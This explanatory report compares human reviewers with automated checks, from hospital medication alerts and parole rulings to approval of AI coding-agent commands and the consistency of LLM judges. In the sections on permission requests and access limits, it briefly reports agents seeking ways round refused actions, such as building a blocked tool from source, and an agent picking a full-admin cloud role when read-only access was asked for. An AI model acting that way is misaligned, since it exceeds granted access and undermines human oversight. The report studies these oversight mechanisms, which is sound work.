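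The usual explanation is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) tested this on the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose. But the study found no sign that clinicians responded less to a new alert over time, or that a heavy workload mattered in itself. This suggests that clinicians were reacting more to how uninformative the alerts were than to general weariness.

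An override isn't necessarily a mistake. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers then judged a sample of the overrides against clinical criteria and considered about half of them appropriate. The average conceals a striking difference between types of alert:

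| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode the two kinds of alert at similar rates, but if the samples were representative, they wrongly dismissed about 6 in every 100 allergy alerts and 69 in every 100 kidney alerts. The allergy alerts mostly needed better software, whereas the kidney alerts were mostly right and clinicians ignored them.

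### Approval fatigue among programmers

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with 93% in its March report. It doesn't describe either sample in enough detail to tell whether users became more lenient in between.

The August account also reports how often people avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a request. Anthropic says 5% had rules allowing any shell command and 43% had nearly as permissive ones, like the blanket Python permissions that auto mode suspends, but it's unclear whether these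 are percentages of all these users or only of those who had written a rule.

Turning off the requests is a decision, unlike the lapse of approving a dangerous command unread, and it may be reasonable on a machine that contains nothing valuable. But it leaves no person to catch a violation, and the user makes the decision before knowing what the agent will try to do.

Anthropic argues that an approval rate as high as 97% suggests many people click without reading, though it concedes that most requests are probably safe. The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people are reading. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those 20 and approve 99.8%. Real users reject 3%, or 300 in 10,000. Those 300 could include all 20 dangerous commands or none of them, since people also reject commands that are pointless or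 that they no longer want.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject. A plan is the agent's outline of how it will do a task, which users can ask to approve before work begins. The contrast shows that users don't approve everything they're shown. But a programmer can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and it's easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a single command, so an attentive user might reject far fewer than 39% of commands.

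Better evidence of fatigue comes from a test in which Anthropic planted a dangerous command and recorded which of 1,053 paid testers approved it. The share who caught it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners who used AI agents, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

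Their care depended heavily on the request. About 77% looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain more privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. Most were more willing to approve requests from an agent in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. Over half said they would never grant access to sensitive data. These are sensible ways to divide limited attention, so a high approval rate is probably due in part to this sorting rather than to carelessness.

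Other answers fit the idea of fatigue better. One interviewee said that reading every request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third said they gave up reading the agent's work altogether when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants. A system that learned from such approvals would base its policy on the person's lapses.

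These findings are self-reported by volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and people may not know how carefully they read. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' results. However, the testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own at risk.

### Do tired judges rule differently?

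The best-known claim about fatigue and official decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That share fell towards zero by the end and jumped back to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

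That conclusion holds only if the cases late in a session are much like the early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard asked people involved in the hearings how the cases were scheduled, and learned that the order wasn't random (*Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, 2011). The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each group. These prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had a lawyer. The approval rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never got tired.

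Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation. The gap between 15% and 35% is also too small to produce a drop from 65% to nearly zero by itself.

Scheduling could account for more of the drop. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, compared with five for refusals. A judge who wants to stop for lunch at noon and finishes a case at 11:54 might hear the next one if it looks like a quick refusal, but leave it until after lunch if it looks like a longer case that may end in release. The last rulings before the break will then mostly be refusals, and the first ones after it will include the postponed cases. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning can produce a sizeable drop without any change in how a judge would decide a given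 case. He concluded that the original study had probably overestimated the effect of fatigue, though his simulations can't show that there was none.

Rulings late in a session did go against prisoners more often, and these objections don't change that. But it is unproven that hunger or tiredness was the cause, and the fall in favorable rulings from 65% to nearly zero shouldn't be used as a measure of fatigue's effect on judgment. To isolate fatigue, a court would have to assign cases to time slots at random and hear them in that order.

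Even if proven, the effect would show inconsistent judgment, which is a different failure from missing a weapon or leaving a command unread. Parole depends on a judgment about the prisoner, and the study had no independent measure of who should have been released, so the mistaken rulings could be the early ones.

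## Does an automated check catch more violations than a person?

Mistakes in giving hospital medicines are easier to count than mistakes in parole decisions, because an observer at the bedside can compare what the nurse gives with the drug and dose the doctor ordered. Hospitals also began adding automated checks long before language models, and researchers measured the error rates with and without them.

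### Bar codes at the bedside

A nurse using a bar-code system scans the medicine package and the patient's wristband. Software then applies a fixed rule, checking whether the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the order.

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) covers an academic medical centre that was introducing such a system. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses, and the researchers also reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders, on wards before and after the change:

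| | Without bar codes | With bar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving medicine, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful events, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in transcribing orders | 6.1% | 0% |

That is about 47 fewer errors and 15 fewer potentially harmful events per 1,000 doses. Transcription errors disappeared, presumably because the software passed on the orders and nobody had to copy them. Timing errors also fell by 27%, but the study found no significant change in timing errors that could have caused harm.

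Nurses gave the medicine in both conditions, so the study compares people working alone with people working with an automated check. The check evidently prevented errors that trained staff would otherwise have made, but the results don't include the software's own miss rate. The wards may also have improved for other reasons between the two sets of observations.

The bar code check only works if nurses scan the right things. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. For example, some staff attached patients' bar codes to a computer cart, and some scanned several patients' medicines in advance and then carried them on a cart. If a nurse scans a code on the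 cart, the software confirms that the medicine matches that code, but the nurse may still give it to the wrong patient. Nurses could make this mistake before bar codes too, but now the records show a successful check.

### Checks on prescriptions

Other software checks an order as the doctor enters it. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 studies that compared computerised ordering with paper. Hospitals with computerised ordering had about half as many medication errors and, in the six studies that measured them, about half as many preventable injuries from drugs. Most of these were before-and-after studies. Computerised ordering also eliminates illegible handwriting, so the automated warnings can't account for the whole reduction.

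*Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* describes five studies, of which three found fewer errors after the switch to software and two found more. Predefined options in the software, which staff sometimes ignored or bypassed, probably caused the increase.

*Prescribing errors in children* reports that recorded errors fell from 1,802 to 683 after the switch to computerised ordering. Errors rated as capable of temporary harm fell from 422 to 284, but their share of the total rose from 23% to 42% because the errors that disappeared were mostly minor.

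Randomised trials are better at isolating the effect of a warning. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes one in which pharmacy software checked prescriptions for certain drugs against patients' laboratory results. Under usual care, 49% of 3,796 prescriptions were for a drug the patient should have avoided or for the wrong dose. The software's alerts reduced this to 33% of 3,639.

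Computerized prescribing alerts look more effective in weaker studies. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that 84% reported better prescribing, but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials did. Most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit.

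Doctors can easily dismiss some alerts, so researchers in Philadelphia tested a "nearly hard stop" that was much harder to override. It appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, 57.2% of these alerts led the clinician to drop the order, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the alert also blocked prescriptions that should have gone ahead, and the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, although none came to harm.

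### How much the software itself misses

Measuring how often the software itself misses dangerous orders requires test orders already known to be dangerous. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys American hospitals about safety, runs such a test. A clinician enters fictional patients and orders into the hospital's working system and records which orders trigger a warning. Almost all of the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which a drug injured or killed a patient. The test also contains harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings about them.

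Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average system caught 53.9% of dangerous drug orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, the systems caught 98% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The scores can't show whether software does better than people, because the test's designers drew on cases in which doctors and pharmacists had failed to prevent the injury.

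Much of the variation comes from how hospitals set up the software. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports running the test on Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug warnings, with every alert switched on. It scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019, and their individual scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%. For drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, the full product scored 100% and the average hospital 22%. A hospital's brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that configuration mattered far more.

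Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the 94% comes from one version of the test. Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off, since clinicians override so many of them. If a hospital turned on every alert to reach 94%, its clinicians might pay less attention to all of them. An organisation that buys an automated check therefore can't assume that its own miss rate will match the vendor's.

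### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic also used planted cases to compare auto mode with people, but it gave both the same ones. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

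The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, Anthropic reported in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. The company also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
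| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks and stopped a command if either one flagged it would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the person alone, but only 0.6 points more than the classifier alone.

That small gain would take a lot of work. If 20 in every 10,000 commands are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a programmer as attentive as these testers would have to answer about 88,000 requests to catch one dangerous command that the classifier missed.

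The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of the ones it missed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The difference is probably not due to chance, though Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands it used, and repeated commands would weaken the evidence. One plausible explanation is that some of the commands looked harmless, so both missed them.

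Fatigue seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat, while the testers' fell from 17% to 5% after 50 or more requests. But even 17% was far below auto mode's rate, so shorter sessions would still have left the testers far behind.

The decline may also overstate how much each person tired. Each tester met only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them get through more of them, so they may be overrepresented among those who had answered 50 or more. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it decided when the dangerous command would appear.

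### Would careful reviewers do better?

With more than a thousand testers, chance has little effect on the main result. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are about 12% to 16% for people and 87% to 91% for auto mode. A more serious concern is that the testers and commands may not resemble the ones that matter in ordinary work.

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands. If they came from the same categories as auto mode's block rules, the classifier had in effect been given a description of what to look for, while the testers didn't know the study was about dangerous commands.

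The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and they may have guessed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong in an environment built for a study. Programmers protecting their own projects would probably read more carefully, but to match the classifier they would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

People who know what they are looking for can do much better than 13.6%. In the visual search experiments, participants looking for tools still found about 70% of the rarest ones. Pictures of tools are very different from typed commands, but the contrast suggests that the testers did poorly at least partly because they weren't looking for danger. Anthropic doesn't describe asking any group to inspect every command for danger, so we can't tell from its experiment how well a careful reviewer would do.

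The planted commands may also have favoured the classifier, because they were clearly dangerous and left little doubt about whether they should run. In real work, the hard cases often depend on what the user meant, such as whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. The classifier has to infer the answer, which the person who wrote the request already knows. Ji and colleagues found an 81% miss rate on such requests, but that figure covers only auto mode, so it doesn't show how many a person would have missed.

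A person who knows what they asked for can still miss a violation. In one incident at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked it. A person reviewing the request would have known that read-only access was enough, but might not have realized how much access the role gave.

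When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on.

### The missing false alarms

Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment measures only misses. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates for this experiment, so the results don't show whether auto mode is better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

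A rough calculation with d′, the measure of sensitivity from the research on long watches, suggests that they wouldn't reverse the result. If auto mode still had the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, its d′ would be about 3.9. If the testers were very good at recognising harmless commands and refused only 1 in 1,000, their d′ would be about 2.0. Auto mode would have to block about 22% of harmless commands for its d′ to be that low.

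Some evidence suggests that auto mode wrongly blocks far fewer than 22% of the harmless commands it reviews. At a 22% rate, a session with only ten such commands would have about a 92% chance of at least one block. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, according to Anthropic. The Gusto figure doesn't establish the false-alarm rate, but it makes a rate high enough to cancel auto mode's advantage look very unlikely.

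### Sessions in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

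Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions address one weakness of the experiment, since the users were doing their own work and had something to lose. But the users weren't randomly assigned to a type of review. Those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or projects from those who kept manual approval, and either difference could affect how much harm occurred. A model did the grading, and Anthropic reports no check of its grades against human judgments. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate how uncertain the two percentages are.

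The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 100,000. Manual approval would then look slightly safer. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, which could just as easily widen auto mode's lead.

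Even if the difference is real, the classifier may not be responsible for all of it. Many users who approve commands manually have written rules that let some commands run without approval, so some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without review. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Part of its advantage could therefore come from reviewing more commands rather than from reviewing them more accurately.

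Differences in session length, however, could bias the per-session comparison against auto mode. Auto mode lets an agent run longer without interruption, which gives it more opportunities to do damage in each session. A comparison of harm per command could therefore favour auto mode more strongly than the per-session comparison does.

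## Does an AI give the same ruling on the same case every time?

A miss rate is an average over many cases, so it doesn't tell the stranded traveller whether her $260 claim would get the same answer tomorrow. The answer could change because the company runs the check again, because she explains the storm in other words, because the company has switched models, or because the check has already ruled on fifty claims in the same session. Researchers study each of these by varying it and holding everything else fixed:

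| What varies | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| The run | How often the verdict changes when the same model receives the same text again |
| The wording | How often a rewrite with the same meaning changes the verdict, beyond the changes that come from rerunning the same text |
| The model | The share of cases on which two models agree, often corrected for chance |
| The point in a session | Whether a case gets the same verdict early and late |

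Much of this research is on what researchers call judges, models that grade the work of other AI systems. A judge's job is much like a gatekeeper's, since both read a case and some instructions and pick a verdict from a short list.

### Repeated runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers to a question was better, and repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, a model gave its most common verdict on a question 86% of the time. The models departed from their usual verdict about 3% of the time on 14 of the questions and about 24% of the time on the other 15. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so verdicts on ordinary cases would probably vary less. He also shuffled the order of the two answers, which may account for some of the changes.

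With the temperature at zero, self-agreement rose to 95%. Another remedy is to run the check several times and take the majority verdict. In this experiment, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. On the unstable questions, 15 runs gave only a 90% chance.

Those models are now old, and a newer one did better. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to accept or reject patches (proposed changes to a program). When they repeated 20 of its reviews at the high-effort setting, no verdict changed, though with so few repeats the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%. At the same setting, the model accepted 25 of the 55 patches (45%) that the researchers had classed as wrong. Some of these acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 patches,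 the failing test may have checked something the original request didn't require. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes an AI code-review tool of this kind.

### Getting it right every time

τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the tasks, in which the agent has to follow explicit rules on matters such as refunds and change fees. The strict airline scores given earlier for PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide are pass^4 scores on a successor, τ²-bench.

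If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark then averages over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts has a pass^2 of 36/45, or 80%.

If a system complies with a policy 90% of the time on every task and its runs are independent, the chance that it complies in all of eight runs, called pass^8, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The same 90% average gives a higher pass^8 when compliance varies between tasks. A system that always complies on nine tenths of tasks and never on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. One that always complies on half the tasks and complies 80% of the time on the other half has a pass^8 of 58%. As long as repeated attempts at any one task are independent, 43% is the lowest pass^8 that a 90% average allows.

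Pass^k mixes consistency with correctness, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time scores zero. Researchers can partly separate the two by comparing pass^k with pass@k, the probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) does this for 13 agents on analytical tasks grouped as "go", "divert" and "stop". The model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% of the 48 "go" tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31%. It failed all 18 "divert" tasks in every attempt, so it was consistent but wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 scores on the "stop" tasks, so on each task it succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three. These tasks test analysis more than compliance with a policy, so the scores are only a rough guide to how a gatekeeper would perform.

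Benchmarks closer to a company's rulebook are also still difficult. In τ-Knowledge, an agent for a simulated bank has to search about 700 documents and change accounts. *FraudBench* (2026) reports that even strong reasoning models had low success rates on τ-Knowledge.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a single pass^k score can also hide changes in individual tasks. After a company updates its gatekeeper, the overall score might stay the same even though the gatekeeper has become unpredictable on some claims it used to decide reliably.

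### Agents under fixed access limits

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under access policies like those that companies use. The operating system enforced the limits, so the agents couldn't disobey them, and they learned of the limits only when an action failed. The study therefore measures how much fixed rule checks hinder an agent's work. It can't show whether an agent would follow the same policy if it were only written in its instructions.

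Each agent attempted 89 programming tasks three times under each of three policies. The strictest policy allowed access only to listed websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Compared with no restrictions, it lowered each agent's success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points and raised its cost per task by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Part of the drop in success was unavoidable because seven tasks were impossible under the policy. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

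The operating system refused the same things every time, but the agents' work became less reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna ran one task 100 times and succeeded in 90% of runs without restrictions and 29% under the strictest policy. If the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row fell from 73% to 2%. On another task it ran 100 times, its success rate hardly changed.

Agents seldom gave up when the system refused something. They tried again or looked for a permitted alternative, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals. If a company used a model-based check instead, each new attempt would be another chance for the check to make a mistake. If the check missed 5% of forbidden requests and its errors were independent, an agent that made ten attempts would have a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Errors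 on near-identical requests are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

### Rewording the policy or the case

A company may rewrite its expense policy to make it clearer without meaning to change any decision. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested what happens to verdicts when someone does this. They gave models records of what an AI agent had done, along with a written safety policy, and asked whether the agent's behaviour was safe. Then they rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. Because verdicts also vary when nothing changes, they calculated

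excess change = (share of verdicts that change after a rewrite) − (share that change on a rerun)

When a policy was reworded without changing its meaning, four small models changed up to 9.1% of their verdicts, beyond the variation seen when the same wording was rerun. For three of the four, the rewrite that changed the most verdicts only moved the exceptions to a section at the front. Between 18% and 43% of the changes were on cases that human annotators had found clear.

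The models did respond to the policy's meaning. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes under equivalent rewrites, so sensitivity to wording may be mostly a weakness of the small, cheap models that companies like to use for high-volume checks.

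Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reworded the question put to the judge, for example by asking whether a statement was "accurate" rather than "factually correct". Across 25 models, rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task tested. Agreement fell most when models rated a summary from one to five, about three times as much as on the next most affected task. A gatekeeper that gives a risk score may therefore be less stable than one that answers yes or no.

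Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that subtracting rerun noise can make an inconsistent model look insensitive to wording. If a model often disagrees with itself on identical text, rewording can add little further disagreement. They found this when they ran the same judge inside agent software and through a direct connection. The agent version seemed less affected by rewording, but only because it was much less consistent on identical text. They therefore don't interpret results for any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

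Rewording the case seems to matter less, though the evidence is limited. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked models to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. When the researchers paraphrased the agent's reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, both well within chance. But accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined the choices themselves, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found that paraphrasing caused no reliable shift in four models. Both studies used neutral paraphrases, so they didn't test wording meant to persuade, such as an explanation an employee writes to get paid.

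### Switching to another model

The two models in the Coin Flip Judge study preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). Yagubyan compares this figure and the 86% with rates of agreement between people in two earlier studies, 81% and 66%, but cautions that those people judged different material.

The percentages also measure different things. The human figures measure how often two people agree. The 86% compares a model with itself, and it is the share of verdicts that match the model's most common verdict on the same case. The share of pairs of runs of the same model that agree would be between 76% and 86%. The 76% figure for different models is closer to the human figures, but it compares each model's majority verdict over 50 runs, which removes most of the noise. Two single runs, one from each model, would probably agree less often. The study therefore can't establish whether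 models are more or less consistent than people.

Two models can also rule differently because they prioritise different principles. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 decisions from five models on the classic legal question of whether a company should break a contract to supply a customer when a later offer would let it compensate the customer in full and still come out ahead.

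GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All five models correctly calculated that breaking the contract becomes profitable at an offer of about $2,001, so the difference did not come from arithmetic. Lawyers also disagree on this point, because some regard a contract as a moral promise and others as a choice between performing and paying damages.

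A company that replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.1 in such a system would thus reverse how it handles broken contracts without changing its written policy. The same instruction can also affect models differently. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, recommends that people disclose which model they used and check important advice with several models.

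The models date from 2025, and their successors may answer differently. The law also allows more than one answer to this question, and a company policy that specified one would probably bring the models much closer together. The 96-point gap is best read as a measure of how much the ruling can depend on the model when the policy doesn't address the question.

### Agreement is not correctness

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a reason to doubt that agreement among several models shows their verdict is right. In the study, GPT-5.4 wrote legal analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three other models then graded how thorough each step of the analysis was, but did not decide the cases themselves.

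The models agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33, so the models' shared way of grading differed from the students'.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and Raina and colleagues call the low 0.09 an artefact of this. The clustering also limits how high the correlations can be. A rough calculation from the 0.09 suggests that even a grader that perfectly captured the students' shared view would correlate with their average at only about 0.5.

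GPT-5.4's predictions agreed with the court in 77% to 82% of 22 cases, depending on its instructions. A program that always answered "violation" would have been perfectly consistent and agreed with the court in 77% of them.

Models can also agree on one reading of a rule when another is defensible. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official grading rules and reference answers. The examiners and models gave similar scores on ten answers. The examiners disagreed on the other five, which all answered the same question. The rules set no penalty for leaving out the decisive section of the law. When an answer left it out but still reached the correct conclusion, two examiners gave it 6 to 8 points out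 of 10, and the third gave it 1 or 2.

On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models scored at or near the majority's level, and three scored between the majority and the stricter examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.33, came near the stricter examiner, and it didn't stay within that examiner's range. The pattern held across companies, model sizes and prices, so the models provided far fewer than 26 independent opinions. Testing models against human reviewers would not reveal this, because a company that picks the model that agrees most with the reviewers will usually pick one that scores like the majority.

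The evidence is one examiner's strictness on one exam question, and a larger panel might have split differently. Still, it suggests that replacing several reviewers with AI can hide gaps in a policy. If two accounts clerks would pay the stranded traveller and a third would refuse, the company can see from their disagreement that its policy needs a rule for cancelled flights. It would not learn this from several models that all approve the claim.

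### Long sessions

There is less evidence on whether an AI gatekeeper's rulings drift over a long session. Auto mode's flat catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is some evidence against drift, but it doesn't show whether the same command would get the same ruling early and late in one session.

Drift should depend largely on what the model receives. If a company sends each expense claim to the model separately, with the same surrounding text, earlier claims can't affect later rulings. But auto mode's classifier also reads the user's earlier messages, so it could rule differently on the same command depending on what the user said an hour before.

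### Turning a policy into logic

Giving the model less to decide can reduce variation. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system for reviewing contracts, which works differently from the airline checker of the same name. The system translates each guideline in a company's policy into a logical formula and a list of true-or-false questions. A language model answers the questions from the text of the contract, and ordinary software applies the formula to the answers.

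One of their examples is a guideline on non-disclosure agreements, under which a company promises to keep another's information secret. The guideline objects to a definition of "confidential" so broad that it covers information nobody has identified as secret. The formula flags the contract if

(W and not M) or (O and not C) or X

where W means that the definition covers written information, M that such information must carry a confidentiality marking, O that the definition covers spoken information, C that someone must confirm it in writing, and X that the contract explicitly waives marking. The same five answers always produce the same verdict, so only the answers can vary.

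The researchers, who work for Fujitsu, tested the system on 95 guidelines and five real contracts. That makes 475 decisions, which the company's legal team had already settled. They ran each decision ten times with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero:

| Method | Correct in a single run | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the original policy | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Model reads the policy and a clarified rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
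| Model answers questions, software applies the formula | 93.4% | 92.1% |

Clarifying the rule made the model more accurate but only slightly more stable. The loss over ten runs was 5.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the original policy. Moving the final decision into software cut the loss to 1.3 points.

Most of the system's errors recur in every run. It gave the same answer in all ten runs on 97.0% of the 475 decisions and the correct answer in all ten on 92.1%. If errors were independent between runs, its 93.4% accuracy per run would have made the second figure about 51%. The system was wrong every time on 4.9% of the decisions, or about 23, and its answers varied on only about 14. Repeating the check and taking a vote could correct some of those 14 but none of the 23.

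The system scored 93.4%, but a program that marked everything compliant would have scored 86.5%. The system missed between 4% and 34% of violations, depending on the contract, though the contract with the highest rate contained only five violations. Fujitsu's researchers tested their own system on one company's private documents, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

A model can introduce errors when it translates the policy. In the confidentiality example, the original guideline didn't mention contracts that explicitly waive marking. The model added that condition, X, when it rewrote the rule to capture its purpose. The addition is sensible, but it extends the company's policy. A translation can also depend on how the policy is worded. *Text2NGAC* (2026) tested this for a system that turns written access policies into formal rules. Accuracy on 38 sentences fell by 7.9 points after a paraphrase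 that kept their meaning, but with so few sentences the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points.

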